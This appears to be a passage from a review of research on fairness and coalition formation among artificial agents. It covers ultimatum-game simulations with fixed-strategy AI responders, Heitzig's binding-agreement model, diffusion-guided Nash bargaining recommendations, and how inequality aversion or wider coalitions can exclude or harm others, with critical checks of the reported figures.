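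In another version, only responders received the fairness reward, and proposers remembered only their own last offer. When the fairness reward or its weight was low, offers fell to 0.3. Raising them brought back even splits, so a designer may be able to get fair offers by changing only the responders. But what agents observe can matter as much as their rewards. When neither side had a fairness reward, limiting proposers' memory was enough to eliminate even splits. A proposer that doesn't remember the responder's threshold can't react to it in the next round.

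### Adding responders that refuse low offers

A designer who controls only some of the agents in a population can still influence the rest. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 human proposers and 100 human responders who copy successful peers in the same role, and added AI agents whose strategies never change. Proposers can offer either 0.5 or 0.1. AI proposers always offer 0.5, and AI responders always refuse 0.1. Santos and colleagues had earlier tested fixed agents that both made high offers and refused low ones, so their results couldn't separate the effects of the two behaviours.

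| Selection strength | AI responders only | AI proposers only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | One leads to high offers and high thresholds | One leads to high offers, but only some responders have high thresholds |
| 1 | A small number is enough for both | Fourteen lead to high offers, but thresholds stay low |
| 100 | About 58 are needed | Offers and thresholds stay low |

As in other copying models, generous proposers give responders no reason to refuse low offers from others. AI responders reject low offers, which gives human proposers a reason to offer more.

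AI responders also give people examples to copy. When every proposer offers half, thresholds don't affect earnings, so responders copy one another at random. By the model's formulas, a single human with a high threshold has a 1% chance of eventually being copied by all the others in this situation. Adding one AI responder that people can also copy raises the chance to about 19%. This effect depends on the model's assumption that people copy machines as readily as they copy each other.

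The figure of 58 is probably too low. If all 100 human responders accept 0.1 and 58 AI responders refuse it, a low offer succeeds 63% of the time and earns 0.57 on average. A high offer earns 0.50, and it does better than a low one only with more than 80 AI responders. At a selection strength of 100, agents almost never copy someone who earns this much less. Under the formulas, high offers have a chance of about $10^{-299}$ of spreading from one proposer to all the others. With 57 AI responders, the same calculation involves a number greater than $10^{308}$, roughly the largest that standard computer arithmetic can handle, and a program would compute the chance as zero. The reported threshold may therefore come from the limits of the software. The advantage of AI responders over AI proposers doesn't depend on this threshold, because no number of generous proposers can make high offers earn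 more than low ones while every responder accepts low offers.

Song and colleagues also tested AI proposers that know each responder's threshold and offer 0.5 only to those that would refuse 0.1. This makes refusing profitable, much as a reputation does in other copying models. They report that about 8 such proposers are enough at a selection strength of 100, but this figure has a similar problem. If 8 of these AI proposers are present and all the human proposers offer 0.1, a strict responder earns 0.04 on average and a lenient one earns 0.10. The strict responder does better only when there are more than 25 AI proposers. These AI proposers also need accurate predictions of what people will accept, and they make the lowest offers to the people willing to accept them.

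Until offers rise, each time the AI responder refuses, it loses 0.1 and its partner loses 0.9. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't include the costs of running or developing the AI agents either.

### Rules for signing and leaving

Stricter voting rules can raise offers, but in Ali's tests with language models, requiring unanimity mostly replaced harmful deals with no deal. Showing proposers how many groups would gain helped. Because voting rules cover only a single vote, lasting agreements also need rules for how members join and leave.

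*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) models agents that can sign binding agreements, combine them into larger ones and cancel them. The main example is a group of countries that link their carbon markets. Everyone covered by an agreement must sign it, and the signatories share the surplus it adds beyond existing agreements. Agents can transfer any amount to each other, and the total surplus is highest when everyone takes part.

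As in Okada's game with renegotiation, an agent that joins late gets a share only of the value it adds, so the same grand coalition can divide its value very differently depending on who signed first. If delivery firms A and B sign first, C joins later, and the firms always divide gains equally, C gets 6.7 a year while A and B get 46.7 each. If all three had signed together, each would have received 33.3.

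Heitzig proves that a grand coalition lasts once it has formed, however patient the agents are. If ending it requires unanimous consent, it lasts because ending it would lower the total payoff, so at least one member would lose and refuse. It also lasts if a single member can cancel an agreement. Cancelling an agreement also cancels every larger agreement built on it, so a member that would gain by ending the grand coalition this way could have cancelled the same agreement before signing, and would have had no reason to sign.

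Unanimous exit is therefore not needed to keep the grand coalition together in this model. However, the model leaves out cases in which one member withdraws and the others continue without it. Unanimous exit would prevent such withdrawals, but it could also trap a member whose circumstances had changed. The model can't measure that drawback because its payoffs never change.

Heitzig proves that the grand coalition forms when there are only three agents, though the proof needs a technical condition on ties if a single member can cancel an agreement. It also forms when agents are impatient enough and every agreement benefits its members, or when every agent prefers every possible grand coalition to any smaller arrangement. With four or more patient agents, it is unknown whether the grand coalition always forms. The agents might keep forming and cancelling smaller agreements in a random order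 forever, though they can't do so in a fixed cycle.

Patience makes the problem harder because patient agents lose less by holding out. Suppose that A and B have signed and C can join for 6.7 a year. If C refuses, it gets nothing this year, but there is some chance that the pair breaks up and C becomes a founding member of a new one, eventually earning 46.7 a year. Otherwise it joins next year for 6.7. With a discount factor of 0.5, C does better by refusing if that chance is above 17%. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 2% chance is enough. Heitzig points out that automated negotiators that can make new offers within seconds would have discount factors close to 1.

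This problem arises because the firms divide only the current year's gain. Joining would give C 6.7 a year instead of nothing, but it would also end C's chance of a better position later. If holding out is worth an average of 15 a year to C, C will refuse. If the firms divide the long-term gain, C receives the equivalent of at least 15 a year plus a share of what the agreement adds. Everyone's long-term prospects then improve, so nobody has a reason to block the agreement. Heitzig proves that with this division, *n* agents form the grand coalition in at most *n* − 1 steps under either exit rule, provided every agreement raises its members' joint long-term payoff.

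To use this rule, the firms have to agree on what each could have expected without the deal, and each has an incentive to exaggerate. The rule also favours firms with good prospects without the deal, so it makes wider coalitions easier to reach but may not make the shares more equal.

### Steering a proposed split

A designer can also have a system recommend a division to the parties. One common choice is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two agents' gains over their fallback payoffs, $(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$. If two agents with fallback payoffs of 0 and 20 divide 100, the solution gives them 40 and 60, an unequal split in which each gains 40 over its fallback.

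Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, used a diffusion model, which turns random numbers into a recommendation through a series of small corrections. It first learns to produce pairs of payoffs similar to those in past negotiations. In the last quarter to 40% of the steps, the method also adjusts the payoffs to reduce a penalty. In simplified form, with weights $w_1$ to $w_3$, the penalty is

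$$L = -w_1\sum_i \log(u_i - d_i) + w_2\sum_i \max(0,\, d_i - u_i) + w_3\max\left(0,\; u_1^2 + u_2^2 - r^2\right).$$

The first term favours a high product of gains, the second discourages payoffs below the fallback, and the third keeps the payoffs within an assumed limit. The table shows the average product of gains as a percentage of the product at the Nash solution.

| Data | Without steering | With steering |
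|---|---|---|
| Artificial negotiations | 24% | 99% |
| People dividing camping supplies | 6% | 54% |
| People dividing books, hats and balls | 67% | 89% |

A network trained only to reproduce human outcomes reached 0.03% on the camping data. Singh and colleagues conclude that imitation also copies people's poor deals, and that steering can correct this.

To apply the method, the designer must know both agents' fallback payoffs and how much weight they give to their priorities. Singh and colleagues say that the method doesn't require the limits of what the agents can jointly achieve, but its penalty includes such a limit. With *r* set to 1, the possible payoffs are modeled as a quarter circle. If both fallback payoffs are zero, the Nash solution there gives each agent 0.71, for a maximum product of 0.50. The reported results with steering imply exactly this product for both sets of human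 negotiations. The scores may therefore measure how close the recommendations come to an assumed target that the actual items can't provide.

In *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, Singh uses a similar method but criticizes the Nash solution for allowing very unequal outcomes. Singh's version aims to give both agents similar payoffs, keep them above their fallback payoffs, and give each at least the value it places on its favourite half of the items (rounded up if the number is odd). The gap between the payoffs, divided by their sum, averaged at most 0.10 across three datasets, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the Nash solution. The reported loss of total value was at most 3%.

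These results are for recommended payoffs, not for divisions of the items. When two agents divide three indivisible items, each agent's reference is the value of its two favourites. They can't both get two items, so if both value all three, every division leaves at least one agent below its reference. The reported average shortfall of almost zero therefore can't hold for actual divisions of three such items. The method also relies on the item values that agents report, so an agent might gain by misreporting them.

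Singh et al. and Singh tested their methods with only two agents. Extending them to three would not by itself prevent exclusion. The system would also have to account for what each pair could earn without the third agent, and for the three delivery firms, no division gives every pair at least that much.

### When stricter responders push someone out

Inequality-averse rewards and artificial responders both raise the smallest offer that responders accept. By the exclusion inequality, this increase can make it profitable for the proposer to leave a responder out of the coalition.

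The utility function that de Jong and colleagues used shows when this happens. Let three agents be worth 1 together and any pair *v*, and suppose that a refusal ends the game. The proposer cares only about its own share. Responders dislike being behind but don't mind being ahead, so their $\beta$ is zero. In a three-way deal, each responder accepts $\alpha/(3\alpha+2)$. In a pair, the partner compares itself with the proposer and with the outsider, who has nothing, and accepts $\alpha v/(2\alpha+2)$. The proposer keeps more by leaving the third agent out when

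$$v > \frac{2+2\alpha}{2+3\alpha}.$$

The table shows the result for a pair worth 0.8.

| Responders' $\alpha$ | Each responder gets in a three-way deal | Proposer keeps | Partner gets in a pair | Proposer keeps | Better for the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.65 | All three |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Either |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.53 | A pair |
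| 5 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.47 | A pair |

Raising $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 1 helps both responders, but raising it to 2 gives one a larger share and leaves the other with nothing. Excluding a player is worthwhile when the pair value is above a threshold, and this threshold falls towards two thirds as $\alpha$ grows.

Changing the proposer's reward works better here, because a proposer with a positive $\beta$ also dislikes being ahead of the agent it leaves out. When the responders' $\alpha$ is 2, a proposer with a $\beta$ above 0.22 includes everyone. At this pair value, a $\beta$ above a third is enough, no matter how much responders dislike being behind. A designer who can change only the responders could require all three agents to sign, though more deals may fail.

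### When a wider coalition harms outsiders

A grand coalition contains every agent in the model, but it may leave out other people the deal affects. If the three delivery firms are the only competitors in a town, an agreement among all three could let them raise prices as well as save fuel.

Suppose that pooling all three firms' routes saves 85, and that without competition they can also charge their customers 15 more. The three firms then gain 100, compared with 80 for a pair that still competes with the third. Adding the third firm raises the firms' gain by 20, but 15 of that comes from customers, so firms and customers together gain only 5. If the firms could charge 25 more, they would gain 110, but adding the third firm would still benefit firms and customers together by only 5. If higher prices drove some customers away, the wider coalition could do more harm than good.

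A coalition's value doesn't include this harm, because it counts only what the members gain. Heitzig assumes that the total payoff is highest when everyone joins, but this total also covers only the agents in the model. The assumption is more plausible for a global emissions agreement, where the countries that suffer from pollution are also parties, than for delivery, where no agent represents the customers.

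Neither an equal split among the firms nor a rule that all three must sign would help the customers. A rule requiring unanimous consent to leave could make matters worse, because a firm that wanted to leave and undercut the others would need their permission.
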